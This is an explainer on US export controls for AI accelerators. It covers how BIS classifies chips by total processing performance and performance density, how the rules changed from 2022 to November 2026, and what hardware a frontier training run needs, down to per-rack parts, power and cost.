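# How export controls identify the hardware needed to train frontier AI: component-level tests and their limits

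## What is a component-level export control test?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the accelerators used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic AI requires, and to the computers that contain them. The stated aim is to keep China and other countries under a US arms embargo from getting computing power that would serve military and intelligence work, including the power to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

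A component-level test is a rule that a regulator uses to decide whether to control an item or system based on one or more of its parts. For example, a seller may need permission to send a server to China because of the chips inside it, even if nothing else about the server would be a reason to control it.

### The basic vocabulary

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian and dual-use exports. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* gives four grounds on which an item comes under the EAR. The simplest is that it was made in the United States, and such an item stays under the EAR however many times it is resold. A foreign-made item also comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set percentage of it,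 known as the de minimis threshold. The other two grounds cover goods that foreign firms make directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology. These two grounds make up the foreign direct product rule, through which BIS claims authority over accelerators made in Taiwan.

Each item then needs a classification. An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is a five-character code: a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group, and three digits for the specific entry. Advanced accelerators belong in 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components, and computers that contain them belong in 4A090. BIS uses the suffix ".z" for products that have an ECCN for another reason, such as encryption, but also contain an advanced chip. Goods under the EAR that fit no entry are labelled EAR99, and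 exporters can send them to most buyers without a licence. *Classify your item* explains that an exporter can get the code from the manufacturer, work it out alone or ask BIS for an official answer. A company employee using a data sheet will therefore often be the first person to apply a component test.

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter reads the reasons for control in the ECCN entry and checks them against the destination on a table called the Country Chart. An X where the two meet means the sale needs a licence, unless it qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a defined class of sales. BIS reviews licence applications under a published policy. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban, or case-by-case review, which leaves the outcome open.

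Two more terms cover what happens after the hardware has left the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a distributor in Singapore sends servers to Vietnam. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, goods that pass through a country count as going to their final destination. An in-country transfer happens inside one foreign country, and BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines it as "a change in end use or end user". Because this includes a change in end use, an operator who starts using a server for a forbidden purpose has made a transfer even if the server never moves. BIS relied on that reading in its rule of November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

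### Items, destinations, users and uses

BIS tells exporters to begin by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. Regulators can base a control on the answer to any of these questions.

Item controls depend on an item's classification, so an accelerator in 3A090 is controlled whoever owns it. Destination controls depend on the country the item is going to. For example, in November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips and servers bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use, because it sees a high risk that goods sent there will end up elsewhere.

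A control on a user applies to a particular company or person. The best-known example is the Entity List, a register of foreign parties. In most cases, sending them any item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods, requires a licence. BIS also considers where a company is headquartered. The licence requirement for advanced chips applies to a firm that is based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or has its ultimate parent there, even when the chips go to a subsidiary in Europe. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

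An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. Long-standing examples cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The newest, from November 2026, covers foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Group D:5 or Macau.

Actual rules mix these types of control. The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier reports its sales every month, so this destination control also depends on who the buyer is. The new data-centre control concerns use, but it covers only hardware in 3A090 (except memory), 4A090 and the ".z" entries, together with related software and technology. The component test therefore comes first, and a chip outside those entries is not subject to the data-centre control, however the buyer uses it.

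### Four forms of the test

Regulators can test parts in four ways. With a performance threshold, they control a part when its measured performance, typically the speed of a chip, passes a limit. With a containment test, they control a larger product because it has a controlled part inside. With a value-share test, they claim authority over a whole product when controlled parts make up a large enough share of its value. With a function test, they apply the rule when the system could not work properly without the part.

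A company outside the United States might assemble a server from eight Nvidia H100 accelerators, two ordinary processors, memory, network cards, fans and power supplies. The EAR measures a chip's speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice its peak multiply-accumulate rate times the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which is far above the level at which BIS controls a data-centre chip. Each accelerator is therefore controlled, but that does not by itself settle the status of the server.

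BIS controls a server if it contains a controlled chip, whether it has one or eight. Building the server abroad does not avoid the control. A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is already subject to the EAR remains so after a manufacturer mounts it in a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The value-share test is based on prices. If US-origin accelerators account for $240,000 of a hypothetical $300,000 server, their share is 80 per cent. If the assembler then adds $700,000 of foreign-made storage, the share falls to 24 per cent, though the machine does arithmetic no faster. The share also depends on the buyer's country, because BIS counts only parts that would need a licence if shipped there on their own. For the original server, the counted share could be 80 per cent for a sale to China and zero for a sale to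 Britain. BIS does not allow this calculation for some items, so an exporter cannot always avoid controls on a chip by surrounding it with other goods.

The obvious model for a function test is US procurement law, which defines a "substantial or essential component" as any component necessary for the proper function or performance of a piece of equipment, a system or a service. An AI server's accelerators meet that definition, but so do its power supplies, since the server does not run without them. BIS instead classifies AI servers by performance thresholds and containment. It uses value shares mainly to decide whether a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR.

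### Why regulators test parts

Nobody sells a frontier model's training hardware as one product with one code. Buyers assemble an AI cluster, which is many servers joined by fast networks, from accelerators, memory, switches, cables, power equipment and cooling. These parts often come from different companies in different countries over many months. The same computing power can also be packaged in very different ways. On the National Law Review figures, 95 servers with eight H100s each and five of Nvidia's large GB200 racks each total between 12 and 13 million TPP. An inspector would seldom find a complete AI supercomputer in a shipment, but could find the chips.

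The other reason is that companies train a model after the hardware has arrived, so an accelerator that will train a frontier model looks the same at the border as one that will rank products for an online shop. BIS faced this problem in November 2026, when it decided to exempt commercial recommender systems from its data-centre control. Sellers who want the exemption have to file a report with BIS, because the hardware alone could not establish the buyer's intended use.

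The law also favoured component-level tests. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside them, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS therefore looked for items to control. This limitation became visible in the mid-2020s, when Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared able to rent time on them in South-East Asia. A component-level test can correctly classify every chip in a Malaysian data centre without identifying who is using them.

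### From October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips, with 3A090 and 4A090 as the main entries. BIS later said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS released a revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. It replaced the chip test's limit on the speed of links between chips with one on performance density, which is computing speed relative to chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the revision also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, in response to buyers who routed chips through third countries.

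In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to a lower level of the hardware by placing high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data, in a new entry, 3A090.c. The same package added two foreign direct product rules (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new ECCN entries and eight revised ones across memory, chip-making equipment and related software and technology.

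The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. BIS proposed to require a licence for exports of advanced chips to any country, then relax the requirement for some countries. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, would have had almost free access, while arms-embargoed countries would have had none. Dozens of others, such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national caps on total computing power. A low-volume exception would have let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence.

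In the rule, BIS also made a rare attempt to control models directly by creating an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company can send them abroad as a file.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The text stayed in the regulations without effect until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the rule and removed the country tiers, the control on weights and the low-volume exception. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, along with a licence exception for companies that develop or manufacture the hardware.

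Between those two dates, BIS loosened one control. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved certain chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau. The chips kept their classification and still needed a licence. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports, so a company could have a better chance of getting a licence to ship the same model of chip to Shanghai from California than from Singapore.

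The latest change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released in mid-November and effective on publication on the 19th. It rescinds the Diffusion Rule, introduces the data-centre control and the five-country licence requirement, and tightens the conditions under which foreign factories may ship advanced chips. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

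### Why recent texts have "SI" in place of "AI"

The November rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, as far as the law permits.

For export controls, the change from "AI" to "SI" affects only wording. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives SI the meaning that US statute already gives to artificial intelligence. It therefore does not refer to machines more capable than people, which is what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. Agencies need not reword older regulations, so both terms will appear in the rules for some time. The November rule still uses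 the phrase "AI Diffusion Rule" and lists the director of BIS's AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division as the contact for technical questions. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition of SI. Until Congress or the President adopts one, "SI chip" means the same thing as "AI chip".

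## What hardware does a buyer need to train a frontier model?

A frontier training cluster consists mostly of a thousand or more identical racks of accelerators, each with its own processors, switches, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is among the best documented of these racks. Its successor, Vera Rubin, also comes in racks of 72 accelerators, so the GB200 is still a fair guide to what a buyer needs.

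Nvidia's documentation lists 18 compute trays per rack, each with four Blackwell accelerators and two general-purpose processors. The rack also has nine switch trays, power shelves, a copper backplane and pipes for liquid coolant. Other companies also sell the rack. GIGABYTE, a Taiwanese server maker, sells a version with its own trays, but its data sheet lists the same 72 Nvidia accelerators, 36 Nvidia processors and nine Nvidia switch trays.

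### What each part does in a training run

Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The accelerator chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and work out how each weight should change to reduce the error. They then combine their results, adjust the weights and start the next batch. A frontier model is too large for one chip to train in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work across tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step.

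**Accelerators** do the arithmetic, nearly all of which is matrix multiplication. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators are also the largest single cost of building an AI data centre, at 39 per cent according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article on an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein.

**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** holds the weights and intermediate results while the accelerator works on them. Manufacturers make it by stacking eight or twelve memory chips and wiring them together vertically, which lets data move much faster than in ordinary memory. One GB200 rack has up to 13.4 terabytes of it, according to Nvidia. An accelerator sits idle when it cannot get data quickly enough, so memory speed matters more with each generation of chip as computing speed pulls ahead. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues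 (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

Server buyers never order HBM separately, because it comes inside the accelerator package. A control on HBM alone therefore mainly affects countries trying to make their own accelerators.

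HBM also shows that a cost share depends on what is counted, since memory is a large part of the cost of making a chip but a small part of the cost of a data centre. The research institute Epoch AI put memory at 63 per cent of what the four largest US designers spent on chip components in late 2025. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports a 90 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 73 per cent for that figure. Bernstein estimates that memory makers receive only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a data centre. The two estimates are hard to reconcile fully, even allowing for Nvidia's gross margin of about 70 per cent.

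**Scale-up switches** join the accelerators inside a rack. Nvidia's version is called NVLink. The trade publication DCD reports that each of the nine switch trays has two switches, and that a rack uses about 5,000 cables totaling two miles. Each accelerator can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes a second, which lets engineers treat the 72 chips almost as one large processor. NVLink is Nvidia's own design, so a buyer who wants another company's scale-up switch usually has to choose another company's accelerators too.

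**Scale-out switches and network cards** connect the racks into a cluster. The GB200 rack has one 400-gigabit-per-second network port for each accelerator. That is less than a tenth of the speed of the scale-up network, so engineers try to keep the parts of the model that exchange the most data within one rack. The switches may use InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers, or Ethernet, which ordinary offices and data centres also use.

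**Optical transceivers** are small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. At the speeds used in training clusters, copper cable works only over a few metres, so most links between racks are optical fibre with a transceiver at each end. Bernstein estimates that networking makes up about 13 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and switches alone about 3 per cent.

**Host processors** are ordinary central processing units (CPUs), which run the operating system, prepare the data and send work to the accelerators. They make up about 3 per cent of the cost. The GB200 uses Nvidia's own Grace processors, but manufacturers can instead use the x86 processors found in most servers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected the x86 version to need much more peak power, because x86 processors cannot share a power budget with the accelerators.

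**Storage** holds the training text and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. When hardware fails, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint instead of from the beginning. Storage is 1 to 1.5 per cent of the cost.

**Power and cooling equipment** accounts for most of the remaining budget. By Bernstein's figures, mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the total, including about 6 per cent for generators and turbines, 5 per cent for transformers, 4 per cent for uninterruptible power supplies and 4 per cent for cooling. The GB200 needs both liquid and air cooling, so a buyer cannot install it in an older, air-cooled server room without adding liquid cooling.

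The breakdown of power use differs somewhat from that of cost. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 server draws 1.53 times the power of its accelerators, that other computing equipment multiplies this by 1.14, and that cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. A site's peak power is therefore about 2.44 times that of its accelerators. The accelerators use about 41 per cent of the total, the rest of the servers 22 per cent, other computing equipment 9 per cent, and cooling and electrical losses about 29 per cent.

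### A worked example

The largest training run with a published compute estimate was for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a buyer wants to do a run of that size in 90 days on Blackwell accelerators.

The calculation needs two more assumptions. One is the peak speed of the chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the B200, a Blackwell accelerator. At 16 bits the speed is half that, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵. The other assumption is that the chips average 35 per cent of peak speed over the run, since they wait for data, wait for each other and sometimes fail. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

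- Work per chip: 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.12 × 10²¹ operations
- Chips needed: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6.12 × 10²¹ ≈ 82,000
- Racks needed: 82,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,130

The result is sensitive to each input. Nvidia's specification for the GB200 rack implies a faster chip, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would reduce the number to about 73,500. The 35 per cent figure may also be too cautious. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, which, given the H100's peak speed, implies that the chips averaged about 57 per cent of peak. At that rate the example needs only 50,000 Blackwells. Epoch warns that its estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI, so the true rate could be quite different. Time matters most, since a buyer willing to wait 180 days could do the same run with half as many chips.

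The table uses the 82,000-chip case, or 1,134 racks before rounding. The rack contents come from the Nvidia and GIGABYTE documents, and the figure of eight HBM stacks per B200 comes from IFP.

| Part | Per rack | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 82,000 |
| HBM stacks | 576 | 653,000 |
| Host processors | 36 | 41,000 |
| Scale-up switch trays | 9 | 10,200 |
| Scale-out network ports, 400 Gb/s | 72 | 82,000 |
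| Power shelves, 33 kW | 6 | 6,800 |
| Scale-out switches | n/a | 3,200 to 8,900 |
| Optical transceivers, 400 Gb/s | n/a | 330,000 to 650,000 |

The last two rows depend on the network's layout, which is commonly a tree. Accelerators plug into a bottom tier of switches, each of which uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the tier above. Switches in the top tier use all their ports for links to the tier below. Giving every accelerator its full 400 gigabits a second all the way up takes five switch ports per accelerator with three tiers and seven with four.

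A three-tier tree of 64-port switches can join at most 65,536 accelerators, fewer than this cluster needs. The buyer could add a fourth tier, which would take about 8,900 switches in total, or use 128-port switches in three tiers, which would take about 3,200. Each accelerator accounts for one link per tier, with a transceiver at each end, so three tiers take about 490,000 transceivers and four take about 650,000. Using copper for the shortest links would cut the three-tier figure to about 330,000. Some transceiver modules serve two ports, and operators often save money by giving the upper tiers less capacity, so a real order could be smaller. These numbers exclude the separate storage and management networks.

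The example needs a site of roughly 220 to 240 megawatts, about a quarter of the size of the gigawatt sites that the largest developers began operating in 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the draw of one rack at 123.6 kilowatts, so 1,134 racks need about 140 megawatts. Epoch's factors for other computing equipment and for the building bring the total to about 224 megawatts. Nvidia's reference design for large clusters gives a similar result. It allows 1.2 megawatts for each "scalable unit" of eight racks, which comes to 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 238 with the building.

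The cluster would cost about $6.7 billion at Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million per rack, which includes each rack's share of the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which gives about $6.2 billion. Bernstein and Epoch made their estimates separately, and the two results are close.

Renting would be far cheaper for a single run. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million at market rates for H100 time, less than a tenth of the price of the example cluster. But the owner of a cluster can use it for years after the run ends. A developer that rents does not have to import any of the parts in the table.

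The example is a lower bound on what a frontier developer needs. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. Grok 4 is also more than a year old, and there appears to be no public compute estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers the total compute of five leading developers but does not break it down by model. Epoch finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year over the long run. If that trend continued, a frontier run in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 410,000 Blackwells running for 90 days. This is an extrapolation, and developers may have spent the extra compute elsewhere.

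### Necessary parts and scarce parts

A regulator deciding which parts to control could ask of each one whether training stops without it, whether another supplier could provide a substitute, and whether ordinary businesses also buy it. The answers below are judgements, and some would differ for a buyer in China.

| Part | Does training stop without it? | Can another supplier replace it? | Is it ordinary commercial equipment? |
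|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes | Partly | No |
| HBM | Yes, at frontier scale | Only among three makers | No |
| Scale-up switches | No, but it slows down | Only with different accelerators | No |
| Scale-out switches and network cards | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Optical transceivers | Yes, in a large cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Host processors | Yes | Yes, sometimes using more power | Yes |
| Storage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
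| Power equipment | Yes | Yes, with delays | Yes |
| Cooling | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Training stops without almost any of the parts listed, so that column barely distinguishes them. A rack is as useless without its power shelves as without its accelerators. The one partial exception is the large scale-up network, which is among the most specialised items on the list. Epoch assumes that xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s, which companies usually install in servers of eight, so a developer can evidently train a frontier model without a 72-chip rack.

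Replaceability distinguishes the components better, though "partly replaceable" covers a wide range of cases. AMD, Google and Amazon have accelerators that can train frontier models. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the gap with Nvidia, but not enough to threaten its dominance. Google and Amazon design their chips mainly for their own data centres, so a foreign buyer may be able to rent them but not take delivery.

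A Chinese buyer's main alternative is Huawei. A report summarised on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page in November 2026 estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre. Epoch had forecast in 2025 that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. If it has, Horinger has the equivalent of about 98,000, compared with about 186,000 for the example cluster. Horinger could then finish the same run in a little under six months, provided that its chips also averaged 35 per cent of peak. Such a run therefore seems possible on Huawei's chips, but it would be slower. IFP notes that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Chinese customers want, so a run of that length would also keep the chips from other users.

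Selecting hardware by scarcity gives yet another list, which includes some ordinary equipment. Bernstein describes utility-scale power as a key bottleneck, with Siemens Energy and GE Vernova expanding their production of turbines. To control every scarce item, a regulator would therefore have to license gas turbines, which power stations everywhere use, and to control every necessary item, it would have to license cables and pumps.

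The parts in short supply can also change within a year, even when accelerators still need the same ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, which makes the chips' computing circuits. It concluded that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production that year. In November 2025, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, said that demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times what it could supply. By March 2026, IFP was describing memory, packaging and advanced logic as all severely short.

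### A few factories behind many chips

Accelerators from different designers depend on the same few manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of HBM. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would make it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory onwards.

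IFP puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at nearly 60 per cent and Samsung's at roughly 20 per cent, which leaves about 20 per cent for Micron. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use HBM in their accelerators, so a buyer who switches between them still depends on these three suppliers.

In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the logic chip and the HBM stacks close together on a shared base. TSMC's process is called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. There are some signs of competition. IFP cites industry sources who say that Amkor, a US-based packaging company, does most of the assembly of H200s for China under an agreement to use TSMC's technology. Intel has a rival process, but it was not yet in mass production for AI chips when IFP published its report.

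Because these suppliers had little or no spare capacity in 2026, making chips for one customer could mean fewer for another. Under BIS's January 2026 licensing policy on sales to China, an exporter of H200s, an older and slower Nvidia accelerator, must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. BIS did not say how it would check these claims, but IFP's report proposes a method.

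IFP's central estimate is based on the number of memory stacks in each chip. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 uses eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is also more than twice as fast as an H200, IFP calculates that the United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gained.

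IFP assumes that the supply of HBM3e is completely fixed, and presents the result as a maximum. The evidence for tight supply is fairly strong. All three HBM makers said they had sold their 2026 output, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. IFP takes this as direct evidence that the two chips compete for production capacity.

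The ratio of 100 to 75 also depends on memory being the limit on B200 production. If packaging were the limit, it would be wrong to compare the H200's six memory stacks with the B200's eight, and the two chips use different versions of CoWoS that share only some equipment. The estimate also applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and selling those uses no memory that could go into other chips. IFP found only weak public evidence that sales from stock would deprive US customers, though it thought some of them might want the chips at the price offered to Chinese buyers.

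The trade-off is likely to become less direct as Nvidia's production shifts to Vera Rubin, which uses the next generation of memory, HBM4, and cannot use HBM3e stacks. SK Hynix and Micron make the memory chips for both types on the same production process, so H200 orders could still reduce the supply of HBM4, but only after the suppliers changed their production plans. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by nearly half by the end of 2026, mostly for HBM4. IFP did not expect the new SK Hynix and Micron plants to reach mass production before 2027.

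A buyer who can get only the older chip needs more hardware because of the same difference in efficiency. On H200s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, the 90-day example would take about 186,000 accelerators and 1.1 million HBM stacks, compared with 82,000 accelerators and 653,000 stacks for Blackwell. The buyer could still complete the run, but would also need a larger network. IFP estimates that the January policy could allow up to about a million H200s to go to China, more than five times as many as the example requires.

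## How do the rules decide that a chip is controlled?

Whether an exporter needs a licence for an H200 or a Blackwell chip depends first on simple arithmetic from its data sheet. ECCN 3A090 uses two measures, a chip's speed and its speed relative to its size. BIS has since added a limit on memory chips, two limits for sales to China, and a presumption about unfinished chips.

### Total processing performance

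Written as a formula, TPP is:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication. Chip makers count this as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the largest input.

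An H100 can do 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion operations as a data sheet counts them:

- At 16 bits: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- At 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same at either length. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest. Exporters leave out the gain from "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline 16-bit speed for the H100 includes that gain, so using it in the formula would give 31,664, twice the correct figure of 15,832. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is also 15,832.

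### Performance density and the thresholds

The second measure divides speed by area:

- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area used to calculate performance density. Manufacturers use these raised transistors at about 16 nanometres and below, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding older silicon. Nvidia lists the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

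BIS combines the two measures in four ways:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 and H200 exceed the limit in 3A090.a.1 more than three times over. Paragraph .b covers a middle band, which Mondaq calls a "gray zone", where exporters have to notify BIS in advance and may later need a licence. BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception for this purpose in October 2023.

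These limits apply to chips that a company designs or markets for data centres. BIS exempts other chips from both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it came under the entry in 2023. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer working cores and a TPP of about 4,707. Its die measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.7. If Nvidia marketed the same card for data centres, it would fall under 3A090.a.2. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to spare gamers, but it makes part of the classification depend on a company's marketing.

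### Why BIS stopped testing link speed

Under its October 2022 rules, BIS controlled a chip only if it had a processing speed of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The reasoning was that a frontier model needs many chips working together, so chips with slow links would be poorly suited to training one. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre product, narrowly met both limits, with a processing speed of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

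The rule tested a chip's arithmetic speed and link speed, and a company only had to lower one of them to sell the chip to China without a licence. Nvidia released the A800 for China in late 2022, with the A100's arithmetic speed and links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

The slower links were only a modest handicap. Much of the traffic in a large cluster passes over the scale-out network, which is slower still, and engineers can rearrange the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The restriction did hinder DeepSeek, whose engineers worked hard to get around the slow links. By then, BIS had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability"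 to the controlled ones, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the link-speed criterion. The A800 and H800 both exceed the 4,800 threshold on processing speed alone. The revision also replaced four sub-paragraphs of speed criteria with the simpler text in use today.

### Many small chips in place of one large one

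If the only test were a TPP limit of 4,800, a designer could avoid it by splitting a fast chip into smaller ones. An accelerator with the same circuits as an H100 but a quarter of its size would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, and a customer could buy four of them. BIS added performance density to prevent this. The smaller chip would have a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would fall under 3A090.a.2.

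A designer can still keep a chip outside the entry in three ways, each with a drawback. The table shows what a buyer would need to match the TPP of one H100 with data-centre chips just below the limits.

| Uncontrolled chip | Chips to match one H100 | Advanced silicon to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP just under 1,600, any density | About 10 | 814 mm² at the H100's density |
| TPP just under 2,400, density just under 3.2 | 6.6 | About 4,950 mm² |
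| TPP just under 4,800, density just under 1.6 | 3.3 | About 9,900 mm² |

A buyer can stay under the limits without wasting silicon by using tiny chips, but has to connect ten times as many of them. Using fewer, larger chips takes six to twelve times as much advanced silicon, which is expensive and in short supply. The performance density test therefore makes staying under the limits more expensive, but it does not make a large cluster of uncontrolled chips impossible.

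Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. The chip has a die the size of the H100's but a TPP of only about 2,368, so its performance density is 2.9. Both figures are slightly below the limits in the middle row.

### High-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024 a company could buy HBM on its own without a licence and mount it beside an accelerator of its own design. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* makes the point that BIS had controlled AI hardware only through its logic chips, although performance depends on memory as well. The new entry, 3A090.c, came with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Its measure is memory bandwidth density:

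- Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes a second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

BIS controls memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves up to 819 gigabytes a second and measures about 11 millimetres on each side, so its density is about 6.8. The memory on gaming cards has a density well below 1. BIS said when it wrote the rule that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit, so in practice the entry covers all HBM.

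An H200 contains six HBM stacks, but BIS does not classify it under 3A090.c, the memory entry. A package that combines memory and logic falls outside that entry if its main function is processing, and BIS classifies it by its TPP and performance density instead. This prevents one product from having two classifications.
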